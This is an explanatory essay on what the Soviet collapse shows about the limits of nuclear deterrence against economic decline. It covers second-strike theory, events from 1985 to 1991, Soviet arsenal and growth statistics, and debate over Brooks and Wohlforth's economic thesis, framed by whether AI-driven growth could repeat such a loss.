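# What the Soviet collapse shows about nuclear security and economic competition, and whether AI could repeat it

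## Nuclear security and the Soviet collapse: terms and events

The Soviet Union and the United States were the two superpowers of the Cold War, the rivalry that split Europe from the late 1940s until about 1990. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. By 1986 it had over 40,700 warheads (Carnegie Endowment, 2005), more than any other country has ever had. Between 1988 and 1990 its leaders gave up control of Eastern Europe, and in December 1991 the state broke up into fifteen countries. No foreign power had invaded it. The United States had grown richer and more technically advanced, and historians still dispute how much that contributed to the collapse.

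The Soviet collapse bears on a current argument about artificial intelligence. Nikita Lalwani, a former director for technology and national security at the White House, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. They argued that as long as nuclear deterrence holds, the wealth and military power a country gains from AI will not necessarily let it dominate a nuclear-armed rival. The Soviet Union is a difficult case for that view because it lost its position in Europe and then broke up, even though the United States never disarmed it. Whether the case counts against their argument depends on what a nuclear arsenal can protect and on what happened between 1985 and 1991.

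### What makes a second strike secure

A second strike is a nuclear attack in reply to a nuclear attack. A country has a secure second strike if, after the enemy's most effective first strike, it could still inflict unacceptable damage in return. This depends more on how many of its warheads would survive than on how many it has in total.

Countries protect their nuclear weapons by hiding, moving or hardening them. Submarines are the hardest to find. Winter-Levy points out that the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, that seawater stops almost all radar, and that engineers design modern boats to be silent; nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other. Mobile launchers are trucks or trains that carry missiles, and their crews keep them safe by moving them and by hiding them under netting or bridges or in tunnels. The enemy knows where a hardened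 silo is, but its concrete and steel can withstand a near miss, so an attacker needs very accurate warheads. Britain has only submarines, while the United States spreads its weapons over submarines, silos and bombers, and Russia and China also use road-mobile launchers.

Surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch. The Soviet military therefore built Perimetr, a system that would permit a launch under certain conditions without any further order once the leadership had switched it on. An attacker who wants to defeat a second strike can try to destroy every weapon at once (strategists call this a "splendid first strike"), cut the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the victim launches.

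In Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a retrospective on the main book about these questions, Charles Glaser, a political scientist at George Washington University, explains why the defender usually has the easier task. He estimates that destroying a modern society takes hits on tens to a few hundred targets, whereas each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. To leave a country with fewer than 200 of its 10,000 warheads, an attacker must destroy more than 98 per cent of them. If the defender doubles its force, the attacker must destroy more than 99 per cent.

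The formula oversimplifies by ignoring that warheads are grouped together. A Soviet Typhoon submarine carried 20 missiles with up to ten warheads each. An attacker who caught a Typhoon in port could have destroyed up to 200 warheads with a single hit, but one Typhoon safely at sea could have hit most of the targets on Glaser's list.

### Mutual assured destruction and Jervis's predictions

When two rivals both have a secure second strike, neither can start a nuclear war without inviting devastating retaliation. Austin Long (2025), in *Variable MADness*, distinguishes this from mutual assured destruction (MAD), a slightly stronger condition in which each country can wreck the other's whole society.

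Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, worked out the political consequences of mutual assured destruction (MAD) in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). The book and related work by Kenneth Waltz and Glaser form the core of the theory of the nuclear revolution. Jervis described MAD as "a fact, not a policy", meaning that both societies stay vulnerable whatever their war plans.

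He argues, roughly, that even the loser of an all-out war can destroy the winner, so victory has no value and a larger arsenal adds little. In his view, no sane leader would start such a war on purpose, but a smaller clash might get out of control, and that risk gives both sides a reason to be cautious even in conflicts well below the nuclear level. He thinks the risk also favours whoever is defending what they already have, because the defender usually cares more about what is at stake and the challenger has to make the first dangerous move.

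This led Jervis to five predictions about superpowers in MAD: they will be at peace, crises will be rare, neither side will be keen to push a bargaining advantage to the limit, the status quo will be fairly easy to maintain, and political outcomes will have little to do with who is ahead in nuclear or conventional forces.

Jervis predicted that the status quo would be easy to keep, but his reasoning was about military challenges to it, and his last prediction mentions nuclear and conventional forces but not economies. Moscow's loss of Eastern Europe in 1989, the year his book came out, therefore counts less against the forecast than it might seem to. He came closest to the economic question when he assumed that nuclear arms were cheap enough, and the American lead in technology small enough, for Moscow to match any system that mattered.

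Scholars dispute how well the other predictions fit the Cold War. Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, counts no nuclear wars since Nagasaki, only two conventional wars between nuclear-armed states, and a handful of nuclear crises. He adds that the division of the world into two blocs, or economic interdependence, could also explain this calm. His main objection is that American governments did not behave as if they were in MAD. For two decades they bought counterforce weapons, which are meant to attack an enemy's nuclear forces, and planned for long nuclear wars. Jervis replied in Gavin's roundtable that leaders on both sides nonetheless treated all-out war as an unimaginable disaster whenever they bargained or faced a crisis. That is a fair defence of his predictions about war and crises, but a weaker defence of what he predicted about the arms race. Jervis granted that his book had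 said too little about why policymakers rejected its advice.

Glaser stresses that the theory covers only pairs of states that are actually in MAD, so its predictions do not apply to pairs such as the United States and North Korea.

### Attack, coercion and being outcompeted

A government may want protection from three different dangers, and a secure second strike does not help equally with all of them.

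Lalwani defines deterrence as persuading an adversary that an action would do it more harm than good. Deterrence applies most clearly to a nuclear attack or an invasion, because each is an identifiable act by an identifiable enemy. The victim can threaten to punish it, and the enemy can choose to hold back.

Coercion means using threats or pressure to make another government give way. Winter-Levy says that nuclear weapons limit how far coercion can go but do not end it, because a state under pressure over its territory or the survival of its regime can raise the risk of nuclear war. Resolve matters more than wealth in such a contest. His example is present-day Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on anything Russian leaders care about enough.

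A country is outcompeted when, without being defeated in war, it has to give up its position or aims because a rival's economy and technology have pulled ahead. Nuclear deterrence offers little protection against this, because a threat to retaliate against another country for having more productive factories would not be credible. The line between being outcompeted and being attacked or coerced is not perfectly sharp, however. A richer rival may build weapons that could disarm the poorer state, which brings back the danger of attack, or may coerce it by attaching political conditions to loans and grain.

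Winter-Levy's example is Russia, a much poorer nuclear state that holds out against pressure. The Soviet case supports a different conclusion, because the Soviet Union was stronger relative to its rival than Russia is now, yet its leaders gave up far more.

### From March 1985 to December 1991

On 11 March 1985 the Communist Party's Central Committee chose Mikhail Gorbachev as general secretary. In November he met President Ronald Reagan in Geneva, where the two declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". On 8 December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

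A year later, on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He also said that every nation should be free to choose its own system, without exception. East Europeans soon tested this commitment. In June 1989 Polish voters gave the opposition nearly every seat it could contest. In September Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and on 9 November crowds passed through the Berlin Wall. By the end of December the remaining communist governments of the Soviet bloc had fallen or promised free elections. Soviet troops, who had crushed reform in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968, did not intervene.

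In July 1990 Gorbachev accepted that a united Germany could belong to NATO, the American-led alliance, and on 3 October East Germany joined the Federal Republic. The members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, dissolved it on 1 July 1991. On 31 July Gorbachev and President George Bush signed START I, which limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules.

On 19 August 1991 hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup, which failed within three days. On 1 December about nine in ten Ukrainian voters backed independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed, and on 25 December Gorbachev resigned.

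### The arsenal in those years

The standard counts come from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that tracked nuclear forces. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists strategic warheads, those on long-range missiles and bombers. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, gives totals that also include shorter-range weapons and, it seems, retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) estimates the retired warheads separately, and subtracting its 1986 estimate from the CNDP total gives almost exactly the Carnegie figure.

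| Year | Strategic warheads, Norris and Cochran | All warheads, CNDP | Awaiting dismantlement, Brookings | Active stockpile, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 9,997 | 39,197 | no figure | – |
| 1986 | 10,212 | 45,000 | 4,277 | 40,723 |
| 1987 | 10,620 | 43,000 | 4,141 | 38,859 |
| 1988 | 11,076 | 41,000 | 3,670 | 37,330 |
| 1989 | 11,540 | 39,000 | 3,183 | 35,817 |
| 1990 | 11,252 | 37,000 | 3,485 | 33,515 |
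| 1991 | 10,164 | no figure | 5,394 | – |

The active Soviet stockpile shrank from 1986, but the strategic force, the part that could reach the United States, kept growing until 1989. At the end of 1991 it was still slightly larger than in Gorbachev's first year, so a shortage of warheads does not explain what the Soviet Union lost in between. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that Russia inherited more than 30,000 warheads, and that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were left with an estimated 3,200 nuclear weapons on their soil, which they later agreed to give up.

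These figures are estimates, but an error of a few thousand warheads would not change the overall pattern. The Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces, so Norris and Cochran had to assume that most multiple-warhead missiles carried a full load, which they thought unlikely. Kristensen and Norris (2013) still complain of excessive secrecy in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*.

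For a second strike, readiness matters more than the total number of weapons. More than 80 per cent of Soviet intercontinental missiles could be launched within minutes, according to Norris and Cochran, but only 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet missile submarines were at sea at any time, compared with 60 to 65 per cent of American ones. About as many Soviet submarines could fire from the dockside as were at sea, and the bombers were not on alert. The Soviet deterrent therefore relied on land-based missiles, some of which were deployed on railway launchers from December 1987. Documents that have come to light since the Cold War raise doubts about how secure Soviet leaders thought their deterrent was.

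### Retreat and dissolution

People often use "the Soviet collapse" to cover two events. The retreat was the surrender of commitments abroad, above all in Eastern Europe, from 1988 to 1990. The dissolution was the end of the state in December 1991.

Different people brought about the retreat and the dissolution. Gorbachev announced part of the retreat and chose not to stop the rest by force. He fought the dissolution until the end, but leaders of the Soviet republics carried it through. The American government was not pushing for it either. On 1 August 1991, the day after he signed START I, Bush warned the Ukrainian parliament against "suicidal nationalism".

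A single cause may therefore explain the retreat but not the dissolution. If the Soviet Union could no longer afford to compete with the West, it had a plausible motive for bringing troops home from Germany. That explains Ukraine's vote to leave less well, since many states have grown poor or lost an empire and survived. The retreat and the dissolution were still connected, because Lithuanians and Ukrainians had watched Poland go free without Moscow using force.

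Nuclear weapons may also have played different parts in the end of the Cold War and the Soviet collapse. Green notes that rival schools of thought about the end of the Cold War all treat MAD as fundamental to the change in Soviet foreign policy. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, for instance, argue that the arsenal gave Moscow a margin of safety that made retrenchment easier to accept. Of the scholars Green quotes, only Kenneth Oye says much about domestic politics. He suggests that a peaceful nuclear environment encouraged liberalisation and decentralisation inside the Soviet Union.

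### The argument in four premises

Someone who sees the Soviet case as a warning about AI would argue that a country with a secure second strike could still lose its position abroad, or even cease to exist, if a rival's AI-driven growth left it far behind. They would add that this could happen faster than it did to the Soviet Union. The argument depends on four premises.

1. **The arsenal was secure.** Throughout 1985–1991 the Soviet Union could have absorbed an American first strike and retaliated with unacceptable damage. If it could not, the case is about a state with a doubtful deterrent and says little about the limits of a good one.
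2. **The rival's superiority caused the loss.** The Western lead in wealth and technology, more than choices and conflicts inside the Soviet Union, produced the retreat, the dissolution or both.
3. **Nuclear weapons do not protect against such a loss.** The failure has to lie in the weapons themselves, so that other nuclear-armed states would face it too, and not only in Gorbachev's unwillingness to use force or threats.
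4. **AI would speed it up.** Growth driven by AI would open a comparable gap between countries, and the gap would cost the weaker side its position in less time than the Cold War took.

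## The view that economic decline forced the Soviet retreat

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) makes the most detailed case that Western superiority caused the Soviet loss. It argues that from the mid-1970s the rivalry with the West became more expensive while the economy supporting it slowed, until almost any Soviet leader would have wanted to cut commitments abroad. Defence took a very large share of Soviet output, the East European allies cost more and more to support, and the Soviet Union had no part in the cross-border production that was speeding up innovation in the West.

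Brooks and Wohlforth explain only the Soviet retreat, not the dissolution. They consider one kind of pressure, the economic cost of continuing the old foreign policy, partly so that evidence could prove them wrong. They disagree with scholars who credit the retreat to "new thinking", the ideas about security that Gorbachev and his advisers adopted. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that Soviet leaders changed their minds but think economic decline was most of the reason.

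### Falling growth

Outside the war years, the Soviet economy grew fast from the 1920s through the 1950s and slowed from 1960 onwards. Western estimates put growth at 5.7 per cent a year in the 1950s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev’s Economy*, reporting on a congressional study, gives average growth of 4 per cent between 1969 and 1975 and 2 per cent between 1975 and 1985.

Economists disagree about the level of such figures but mostly agree on their direction. Official Soviet statistics greatly overstated output, yet they show a steeper slowdown than the CIA's revision of them. The Russian economist G. I. Khanin's estimates were more pessimistic than the CIA's. An official in 1985 could have concluded either that the economy was stuck in slow growth or that it was about to shrink, depending on which numbers they believed.

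Growth of 2 per cent was also worth less in the Soviet Union than in a market economy. Factories made poor goods and neglected maintenance, so a large part of each year's output only replaced things that had worn out. Some output was useless from the start. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (Long 2018) repeats the example of glassmakers who met targets set in square metres by making thinner glass, more of which broke. Brooks and Wohlforth write that most economists suspect a Soviet-type economy growing at 3 per cent was in effect standing still.

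Soviet leaders cared most about how their economy compared with that of the United States. The CIA estimated that Soviet output peaked at 57 per cent of American output in 1970, though the agency's own economists thought this estimate too generous. The American economy grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one in the decade before Gorbachev took office.

Even small growth gaps of this size compound over decades. If one economy grows 1.5 points a year faster than another for 25 years, the ratio between their outputs changes by a factor of about 1.015²⁵, or 1.45. A country that began with 57 per cent of its rival's output would end with 39 per cent. If the rival spends a constant 6 per cent of its output on defence, the poorer country has to spend 10.5 per cent of its own output to match it at the start and a little over 15 per cent at the end.

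The real gap in growth rates before 1985 was smaller and had not lasted as long. A gap of one percentage point a year changes the ratio of Soviet to American output by a factor of about 1.10 over ten years. If the Soviet Union still had 57 per cent of American output in 1975, it would have had about 52 per cent in 1985. That decline alone would hardly have been a reason to give up Eastern Europe.

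Brooks and Wohlforth answer that similar gaps have led great powers to retrench before. Between 1893 and 1913, British growth lagged German growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year, and Britain cut its commitments and sought better relations with its rivals, including Germany. (Their totals for the period, 56 per cent growth for Britain and 90 per cent for Germany, imply a gap nearer to 1 point, which makes the parallel closer.) But Britain kept its empire for decades afterwards, so the comparison fits a Soviet leader economising better than one giving up every ally he had in Europe.

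Brooks and Wohlforth also give reasons why decline should have hurt the Soviet Union more than Britain. Britain had several rivals, which used part of any gain to compete with each other. The Soviet Union had one main rival, and the other large advanced economies were on that rival's side. The Soviet Union was also a challenger, and a challenger that has stopped catching up has to find another role, whereas a leading power can decline for a long time and still be first. This reasoning is plausible, but Brooks and Wohlforth call the Soviet combination of circumstances unique in modern history, so nobody can check it against a second case.

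### Why growth slowed

If the arms race caused the Soviet slowdown, the West weakened the Soviet economy; otherwise, the economy slowed for internal reasons and the rivalry only made the slowdown dangerous. The usual reference on this question is Easterly and Fischer's *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995). Its data, available as the World Bank's *The Soviet Economic Decline Dataset*, are annual series for the whole country from 1928 to 1987 and for each republic from 1970 to 1990.

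A regression across many countries predicted growth from investment and human capital, mainly education. Compared with that prediction, the Soviet Union did worse than any other country from 1960 to 1989, and its relative performance deteriorated over time. This finding is about waste more than slow growth, because many countries grew more slowly but none fell so far short of the growth predicted from its investment and education.

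Economists had usually blamed the Soviet decline on "extensive growth", which means adding more machines and buildings instead of using them better. Easterly and Fischer pointed out that Japan and South Korea had relied on new capital just as heavily. They thought the Soviet problem was that machines were poor substitutes for workers, so a second lathe was of little use without a second person to operate it.

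Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The extra output from one more unit of capital, relative to one more unit of labour, is proportional to (K/L)^(−1/σ), where K is capital and L is labour. Many growth models set σ at 1, so doubling the capital per worker halves this relative return. Easterly and Fischer estimated σ at 0.37 for the Soviet Union, which means the same doubling divides the relative return by about 6.5. When returns fall that fast, a country cannot keep growing for long by building factories.

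In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (2008), Beare found a mistake in their equation. The equation gave each decade its own rate of technical progress, but it also let the level of technology jump at the start of each new decade. The figures below come from Saul's presentation *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* (2017), which compares the two sets of estimates.

| Estimate, using CIA data | σ | Technical progress, 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980–87 |
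|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly and Fischer | 0.37 | 1.09% a year | 1.10% | 1.16% | 1.09% |
| Beare's correction | 0.75 | 2.90% a year | 1.35% | 0.61% | −0.14% |

In the corrected version, machines replace workers fairly well and technical progress dwindles instead, though the margins of error are much wider. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism, then changed the model again and still found a low elasticity, this time with falling productivity growth. Saul estimated the elasticity at 0.37 to 0.40 using CIA data, but at 0.69 when she replaced the CIA's output and labour figures with those of the Conference Board, an American research group.

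So the size of σ is still uncertain. The fall in productivity growth looks better established, because Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, describes almost the same path as Beare's correction, with growth of 2.8 per cent a year in the 1950s and then a steady fall to below zero in the 1980s.

Defence plays only a small part in these results. Easterly and Fischer also ran a regression on military spending and found an effect that Saul describes as "not very significant". They concluded there was some evidence that the defence burden had "modestly contributed" to the Soviet failure. They had called the evidence tentative in their 1994 working paper, where they also found that ordinary factors, such as starting income, education and population growth, explained well why some Soviet republics grew faster than others.

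On this evidence, the arms race explains only a small part of the slowdown, and most of it came from how the Soviet Union invested and how poorly it adopted new techniques. Premise 2 can still hold, because a country whose slowdown began at home may lose its position to a rival that is not also slowing down. But it holds only in a weaker form, in which the West outgrew an economy that was already failing for other reasons.

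### The defence burden

Brooks and Wohlforth's argument requires only that defence spending took up a large share of an economy with little to spare, not that it caused the slowdown. The estimates they and Long quote range from 6 to 40 per cent of output.

| Who made the estimate | Share of output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, before 1976 | 6–8% | Abandoned after new information came in |
| CIA, 1976 | 11–13% | The revised figure |
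| Oleg Baklanov, party secretary for the defence industry | Under 12%, later up to 15% | An official defending his budget |
| CIA, for 1980 | 15% | Later history of the CIA's estimates |
| CIA, 1986 | 16–18% | Broad definition, including aid to allies |
| Clifford Gaddy, American economist | 20% | Share of the workforce in the defence sector |
| Irina Bystrova, Russian historian | 25% | The military-industrial complex in the 1980s |
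| Robert Gates, head of CIA analysis in the early 1980s | 25–40% | Instinct, by his own account |

The range is so wide because Soviet prices were a poor measure of real costs. Officials set the price of a tank by decree, and conscription kept soldiers' pay low. Some nominally civilian bodies also did military work. Even an honest budget would not have settled the figure. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, had the US Air Force's accounts and could still assign only about half the money to particular missions.

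The size of the whole economy was just as uncertain. In 1967 Gertrude Schroeder, a CIA analyst on assignment in Moscow, went shopping in shabby clothes and a headscarf to pass as a Soviet citizen. She concluded that the agency's comparisons made Soviet consumers look much better off than they were. Overestimating the economy also makes the military burden look smaller. If the Soviet economy was only three-quarters as large as the CIA thought, and military spending was as estimated, then the military's share of the economy was 21 to 24 per cent rather than 16 to 18 per cent, which is close to Bystrova's figure.

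Critics often say that the CIA missed the Soviet decline altogether. Long compares two accounts from 2018. In one, Andrew Marshall, former head of the Pentagon's office for long-term assessments, and Abram Shulsky, a former defence official, complain that the agency's numbers gave no sense of crisis. In the other, the historian Marc Trachtenberg replies that the agency and academic economists understood the slowdown well and reported it for years.

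Both sides can quote Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director under President Carter. He told Congress in 1979 that low growth could squeeze Soviet resources "to the point where something has to give", but wrote in 1991 that neither he nor his analysts had reached that conclusion. Long mostly agrees with Trachtenberg about the economy as a whole, and with Marshall and Shulsky about the defence burden before 1976. Both sides accept that growth fell, and they disagree mainly about how strongly the CIA should have warned of it.

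Brooks and Wohlforth say the Soviet defence burden was at least four times the American one, while Long, in *Variable MADness*, says it was probably at least double. Long's claim is safer, because American defence spending was roughly 5 to 6 per cent of output in the early 1980s, so a Soviet burden of 15 to 20 per cent was between two and a half and four times as heavy.

Brooks and Wohlforth's argument nonetheless works at both the low and the high estimates of defence spending. Suppose an economy with an output of 100 grows by 2 a year, while defence spending grows by 4 per cent a year. If defence spending starts at 16, its growth takes 0.64 of the extra 2, or about a third. It takes about a quarter if defence spending starts at Baklanov's 12, and half if it starts at Bystrova's 25. If the economy grew by 5 a year, those shares would be 13, 10 and 20 per cent. A slowdown from 5 to 2 therefore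 makes the military's share of new output two and a half times as large, whichever estimate is right.

In October 1981, CIA director William Casey sent President Reagan a paper with this reasoning. It forecast that Soviet output would grow too little each year to meet rising investment needs, keep defence growing at the old rate and appreciably improve living standards all at once.

None of the estimates shows that the Soviet Union could no longer sustain its military burden. That burden had been heavy for decades, and nobody knows how large it must get before a state has to cut back. Soviet leaders could also hold military spending down without giving anything up abroad. Leonid Brezhnev and the two leaders who followed him capped its growth, and CIA analyses from the 1980s found that purchases of new weapons had levelled off, though they remained high.

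The military burden was heavier on science than on output. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that military research and development took 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles spent on science, or 80 per cent. Bystrova puts the share at 75 per cent and adds that the military sector took the best technical people. Because the country's main problem was weak technical progress, diverting this money and talent may have done more damage than spending on tanks. Easterly and Fischer's regression uses military spending, so it would not necessarily detect this damage.

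### Allies and computers

Eastern Europe had become expensive to hold. The Soviet Union sent its allies energy and raw materials in return for manufactured goods, most of which would have sold badly or not at all outside the bloc. This exchange got worse for Moscow as Soviet producers used up the easiest deposits, so that each extra tonne cost more to extract, and as East European goods fell further behind world standards. After the Solidarity movement rose in Poland and the government imposed martial law there in 1981, Moscow also funded large subsidised loans to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria. The allies' growth dropped from 3.2 per cent a year in 1971–80 to 0.9 per cent in 1981–85.

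The CIA estimated that the cost of maintaining the Soviet position around the world more than doubled between 1970 and 1982. The Communist Party's Central Committee put foreign aid alone at 2 per cent of output at the beginning of the 1980s. Adding these sums to the CIA's 16 to 18 per cent would be double counting, because that figure already includes aid to the bloc. These costs tie the economic problem to Eastern Europe in particular. Moscow could save money on missiles without letting Poland go, but to save money on Poland it had to cut the subsidy. Even so, it might have done this by charging its allies world prices while keeping its troops in place.

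Brooks and Wohlforth add to older accounts by pointing to a change in how Western companies worked. By the late 1970s, developing advanced products had become so costly and risky that firms which had guarded their technology began to share it. One study of information technology and biotechnology found an average of 6.5 new alliances between companies a year in 1970–75 and 271 a year in 1984–87. Companies also spread production across borders and invested more in foreign plants. By many estimates, over 90 per cent of the alliances of the 1980s were within Western Europe, Japan and North America. Soviet industry had to make almost all its key components inside its own bloc.

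In 1987 Soviet factories produced 51,000 personal computers and American factories produced 8,668,000, or 170 times as many. Personal computer output is a poor measure of military electronics, which had priority in Soviet industry, but it better reflects the civilian base on which military electronics increasingly depended. Some Soviet officers worried about what this civilian gap would mean for the next generation of weapons.

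In the 1950s the Soviet Union closed technological gaps in missiles and thermonuclear weapons by concentrating its resources on them, but its economy was then growing faster than it ever would again. When senior officers asked for a similar crash programme in microelectronics in the early 1980s, growth was far slower, which made the programme harder to fund.

Espionage was a cheaper way to keep up. Long cites an American intelligence estimate that stolen technology saved the Soviet Union more than $1 billion in development costs between 1976 and 1980. From 1982, the Reagan administration and its allies expelled Soviet agents and enforced export controls more strictly. Long thinks this almost certainly raised the cost of competing, though nobody can know how much it hastened the end of the Cold War. Stolen designs were also hard to apply. Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, later recalled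 agents' frustration when Soviet industry could not use what they sent home.

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that this helps explain why Soviet leaders opened up to the West, when earlier Russian governments had responded to backwardness by holding down consumption and relying on themselves. Western governments restricted the sale of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and Moscow could not expect them to relax the rules unless it adopted a friendlier foreign policy. In 1987 it legalised foreign direct investment for the first time since the 1920s. In December 1988, the month of Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations, it allowed foreigners to hold majority stakes in joint ventures.

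The argument is least certain about how far the prospect of Western capital and technology drove the retreat. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that Moscow began large unilateral cuts without solid guarantees that it would get either in return. Better access to the world economy made a retreat more attractive, but Soviet leaders did not insist on getting it first.

### From decline to retreat

Shortly before he took office, Gorbachev said that the country could enter the new millennium as a great power only if its economy sped up. At first he tried to achieve this without changing foreign policy. The plan for 1986–90 raised military spending, he escalated the war in Afghanistan to try to end it, and he agreed to send more arms to allies in the Third World. He expected "acceleration", an economic drive that relied heavily on the defence industries, to pay for all this. But in October 1986 he told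 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

Acceleration failed, as the figures that Brooks and Wohlforth collected make clear. The good result for 1986 came from the harvest.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | −12% | −13% |
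| Budget deficit, share of output | 2.4% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| Internal debt, share of output | 20% | 22% | 36% | 43% | 55% | no figure |

Gorbachev's foreign policy became radical only in 1988, when the failure was plain. After he announced the troop cuts that December, the Politburo discussed whether to publish the true cost of defence to answer critics at home. Gorbachev refused, arguing that the cuts would look absurdly small if people knew how much the country was spending.

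The timing fits Brooks and Wohlforth's account, but the table also shows problems with it. Output was still growing slowly in 1988 and 1989, when Moscow announced its withdrawals and let the East European governments fall. Production did not collapse until 1990, too late to have caused those decisions, although the collapse may well have weakened Moscow's bargaining position over Germany that year.

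The other problem is that Gorbachev's attempt to avoid a retreat caused part of the economic pressure that pushed him towards one. The figures that did get much worse before 1989 were the deficit and the debt, which Brooks and Wohlforth themselves trace to the failed acceleration policy. The West's lead explains why he made the attempt, but not why he handled it so badly.

### Other ways to respond to decline

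A declining power can tax its people harder, freeze military spending and wait, give up distant clients while keeping neighboring ones, or put up with stagnation. If all of these options were open to Moscow in 1988, decline explains why it was looking for a new policy but not why it chose the one it did. Robert English, who wrote a history of the Soviet reformers, made this kind of criticism in an exchange with Brooks and Wohlforth in 2002.

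Brooks and Wohlforth's first answer is that Soviet leaders had already tried milder options. Politburo records from 1980 to 1984 contain many anxious remarks about the country's falling relative power. During the Polish crisis of 1980–81, the leadership privately ruled out an invasion, and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, reportedly said that "the quota for our interventions abroad has been exhausted". Gorbachev then spent three years on his policy of "acceleration". Brooks and Wohlforth find the delay unsurprising because governments need time to recognise a trend and usually try easier remedies before painful ones.

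Their second answer is a test, the best part of the article. If new ideas drove the retreat, officials who rejected those ideas should have wanted a different foreign policy. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore looked at what conservatives in the army, the KGB, the party and the defence industry said and did. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, agreed afterwards that the country had needed to leave the Cold War: "We simply lacked the power to oppose the USA, England, Germany, France, Italy". Igor Belousov, who oversaw the defence industries, told colleagues during the START negotiations that the Soviet Union could accept a disadvantage of two to one, or worse, because of the state of the economy.

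Conservative and liberal critics of Gorbachev's economic policy also agreed on this point. Nikolai Ryzhkov and Yegor Ligachev wanted to improve central planning, while Yegor Gaidar and Grigory Yavlinsky wanted a rapid move to markets. Both programmes would have cut spending on the Soviet position abroad more than Gorbachev did.

Much of this evidence comes from interviews and memoirs of the 1990s, so hindsight may have shaped it. Brooks and Wohlforth fairly reply that the men who gave it blamed Gorbachev for destroying their country and had every reason to claim that it could have continued the Cold War, yet most did not. Baklanov did argue that the burden was bearable, but he persuaded few of his colleagues.

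The conservatives went along with the retreat, but they might not have chosen it themselves. Brooks and Wohlforth admit that nobody will ever know how far the conservatives wanted to retreat, because reformers were already carrying out the retreat. They also say their evidence concerns the general direction of Soviet policy, and they allow that ideas may explain particular decisions.

Some of those decisions, however, turned a cheaper foreign policy into the loss of Eastern Europe. In 1988 the reformers wanted both alliances to break up, leaving two superpowers in a calmer world. By July 1990 Moscow had instead accepted a united Germany inside NATO. Brooks and Wohlforth attribute the final defeat to shortages that by then were overwhelming every kind of policy. But Yazov's wish to "reduce, reduce, reduce" the most expensive weapons would have been compatible with keeping a smaller garrison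 in East Germany and bargaining hard over that country's future.

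## The view that the arsenal did all that nuclear weapons can do

Economic decline gave Soviet leaders a reason to save money, but it does not explain why they felt safe giving up the land between their border and NATO. Napoleon and Hitler had both invaded Russia across it, and Stalin took control of Eastern Europe after 1945 partly to keep future invaders at a distance. Some political scientists argue that nuclear weapons had since removed that danger. They think the Soviet arsenal served its purpose of preventing an attack, and that the alliance and then the state collapsed for other reasons.

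The modest version of this view is that the collapse does not count against the theory of the nuclear revolution, because its theorists never claimed that warheads could save an empire or an economy. The bolder version is that nuclear security helped bring about the Soviet retreat by making it safe.

### Safety from conquest

According to a reader's 2021 notes on Kenneth Waltz's 1993 article *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, Waltz thought nuclear weapons were of little use for attack or defence. Their only effect, in his view, was to make threatening a nuclear power's vital interests so dangerous that no state would try.

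Waltz firmly believed in nuclear deterrence, but he expected economic rivalry to continue under its protection. He thought a country could be quite safe from invasion and still have good reason to fear falling behind, and he gave four reasons. States still have to look after themselves, so they still care who is ahead. Economic strength builds on itself, so a small lead now suggests a larger one later. Great powers that cannot fight each other compete for influence through trade and finance instead. Wealth is also a reserve against dangers that nobody can foresee.

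He wrote this after the Soviet collapse, but the article did contain a forecast about Russia. Waltz (2008), in *Uluslararası Politikanın Değişen Yapısı*, the authorised Turkish translation, argues that the world still had two great powers, though in an altered form, because Russia could take care of itself and no new great power had emerged. Seven years after the original article, Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, described the United States as alone in the world. He listed Russia among the countries that might become great powers again, but only "in a more distant future". Russia had kept thousands of warheads throughout, which protected it from attack but did not preserve its rank. By Waltz's own measure, rank also depends on population, resources, economic capability and political competence.

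The best evidence that the arsenal worked is that nobody attacked the Soviet Union even as it collapsed. The last time the Russian state had collapsed, Germany occupied Ukraine in 1918, British, French, American and Japanese troops landed at Russian ports, and Poland fought for territory in 1919 and 1920. In 1991 there was an attempted coup and the republics left the Soviet Union, but no foreign government tried to seize Soviet territory.

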